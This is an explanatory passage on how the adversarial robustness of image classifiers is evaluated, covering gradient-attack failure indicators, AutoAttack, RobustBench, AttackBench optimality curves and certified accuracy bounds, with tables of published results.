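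The simplest gradient-free search tries random points. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand for each of about a hundred images. If this finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, something is wrong with PGD. If it finds none, that is very weak evidence of robustness. For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights of equal magnitude on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and its boundary is half the L-infinity budget away from the image. A single FGSM step crosses the boundary easily. Uniform random noise changes the margin by an amount whose standard deviation is only 1/48 of the change needed, so random sampling would practically never succeed.

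### Six indicators of failure

Pintor and colleagues turned many of these checks into automatic tests. They list six ways a gradient attack can fail, and for each they give an indicator that detects the failure and a way to fix it.

| Failure | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | The loss varies by 10% or more among very close points | Average over random changes |
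| Implementation error | The attack found an adversarial example but returned another point | Return the best point |
| No convergence | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More iterations or longer steps |
| Non-adaptive attack | The image fools a stand-in network but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unreachable wrong label | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

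Here "no budget" means that only the valid pixel range limits the change. The first two indicators and the last one need only ten images. The tester checks the gradients first, then runs the attack on all images, and then looks at the remaining indicators.

They applied this procedure to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
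|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

The attacks failed for different reasons. The original test of ensemble diversity used only ten PGD steps, and 100 steps were enough to break the defense. The k-winners-take-all network has such a jagged loss that its gradients are nearly meaningless, so the repaired attack averaged over 2,000 random changes to the image. Two indicators still showed a problem, so the network's true robust accuracy may be below 9%. In the JPEG test, the original attack targeted a stand-in network without the compression. On deep neural rejection, DLR did worse than cross-entropy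 because the logits were often nearly equal, which made DLR's denominator extremely small.

The indicators gave no warnings on two control networks, an undefended one with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. But on six other published robust networks, the attack without a budget failed on two to ten of the ten images. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

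A search that fails with an unlimited budget has a fault, but the fault may not matter within 8/255. One of the six, by Carmon and colleagues, scored 59% and 55% under the two versions of Auto-PGD, and the full AutoAttack leaves it at 59.53% on the whole test set. For another, by Stutz and colleagues, the fault does seem to matter. Both versions of Auto-PGD left it at 90%, but *Adversarial Frontiers* reports 0% at the same budget for what is probably the same network.

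### AutoAttack's test of published models

AutoAttack covers several of these checks by combining four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, run once.
2. Auto-PGD on the targeted form of DLR, run against each of nine wrong classes.
3. The minimum-norm attack FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

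Each gradient attack gets 100 iterations per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure for 13 of them, and more than 30 points below it for eight. One MNIST network fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. In seven of nine further tests, on defences with random components, robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure.

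The value of combining different attacks is clearest on individual CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang | 31.40 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 15.50 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
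| Xiao | 52.40 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Targeted DLR was the most reliable component, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four. Cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59.

On the Xiao network, which uses k-winners-take-all, the search without gradients beat all three gradient attacks, a classic sign of gradient masking. Pintor and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 9% on a network with the same defence, so AutoAttack's estimate of 18.5% is probably still too high.

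Square Attack can also warn a tester who has only run Auto-PGD on cross-entropy that the search failed. Croce and Hein's main results include ten CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell by more than 10 points. Square Attack beat cross-entropy Auto-PGD on six of them. Among the other 18, it did so only on the Atzmon network, whose cross-entropy gradients are masked. A Square Attack win on CIFAR-10 is therefore a reliable sign that the search failed, but the lack of a win is only weak evidence that the search succeeded.

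Square Attack beating the cross-entropy attack is a much less informative warning sign on MNIST. It happened on all nine networks, including some for which AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by only one or two points.

### Current benchmark figures

RobustBench ranks networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack but replaces that figure if someone finds a stronger attack. Its top CIFAR-10 entry for the 8/255 budget has 73.71% robust accuracy and labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The network is a very large WideResNet-94-16 trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images.

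The second entry shows why the replacement rule matters. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 and adds an operator that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 75.28%, the figure Bunzel gives for the most robust model. Auto-PGD with BPDA then lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the top entry's figure, so the apparent lead of about 1.6 points came from a weakness in the test.

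RobustBench also flags an evaluation as potentially unreliable if Square Attack outperforms the gradient attacks. The MeanSparse entry is not flagged, which fits the evidence above that this check misses many failures.

### Accuracy as a curve over budgets

A single robust accuracy figure doesn't tell a tester how much a better attack would lower it. *AttackBench* addresses this by running many attacks and keeping the shortest successful change for each image. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget then gives one curve for each attack and a lower curve for the best results combined. The score for an attack, called its optimality, compares the areas under these curves:

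optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve and A* is the area under the combined curve, both measured up to the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. A₀ would be the area if the attack never succeeded. With A₀ = 1.8, A = 0.9 and A* = 0.6, the attack scores (1.8 − 0.9)/(1.8 − 0.6) = 0.9/1.2, or 75%.

The benchmark covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allows each implementation 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks always helped.

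The gap between software libraries also appears on ImageNet, where one library's Auto-PGD scored 97% in L-infinity and the original code scored 39.1%. The library's use of DLR by default, where the original used cross-entropy, is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because three of the four ImageNet networks were adversarially trained and the two losses usually give similar results on such networks.

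*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) builds on this method. It calls the combined curve the attack frontier and looks for small groups of attacks that come close to it with a fixed amount of computation. It chose the groups using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others. The table compares the largest groups, which use up to 12,000 passes per image, with AutoAttack on those 13 networks.

| Norm | Optimality at least as high as AutoAttack's | Accuracy at the standard budget at least as low | Mean difference in accuracy |
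|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The results are strongest for L2, where the new group matched or beat AutoAttack's accuracy figure on all 13 networks even with 4,000 passes. On one ImageNet network, the largest group lowered robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. For L-infinity, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the standard budget.

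The optimality scores favour the new groups, because those groups were chosen from the same attacks that define the frontier. AutoAttack's curve is also an approximation, drawn through points at ten budgets. The accuracy figures at the standard budget are a fairer comparison.

Using whole curves also changes which networks look best. As the L2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. For L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places. Some of these moves are probably due to chance, since the tests used 1,000 images and several networks are within a point of each other.

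Other disagreements between rankings reflect real crossings between the robust accuracy curves. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network by Wang has 70.3% robust accuracy and one by Maini has 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reverses, and the area under the whole curve is slightly larger for the Maini network. Both rankings are correct, but a tester who cares about a particular budget should use the accuracy at that budget, because the area also includes accuracy at budgets that may not matter.

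The curves can also save computation. More attacks can only lower a network's curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older network's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new network without finishing the run.

### Certified bounds

Even an attack with 100% optimality may overestimate the distance to the boundary, because optimality is measured against a frontier that includes only the attacks tried so far. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that its pool contains only gradient attacks, so it doesn't faithfully test models with masked gradients.

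Only a proof can limit the error from the other side. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any adversarial example within the budget. The true value therefore satisfies

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Croce and Hein's results include an MNIST network whose lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are close. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, its certified accuracy is 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. Only 64 of the 10,000 test images are therefore undecided, meaning neither certified nor successfully attacked. The original evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, which would have left 306 undecided.

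Such narrow gaps are rare. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs usually require a network designed for them, and that checking even an ordinary network of modest size can take too much computation. The proofs also cover only the images tested, so they don't guarantee anything about new ones.
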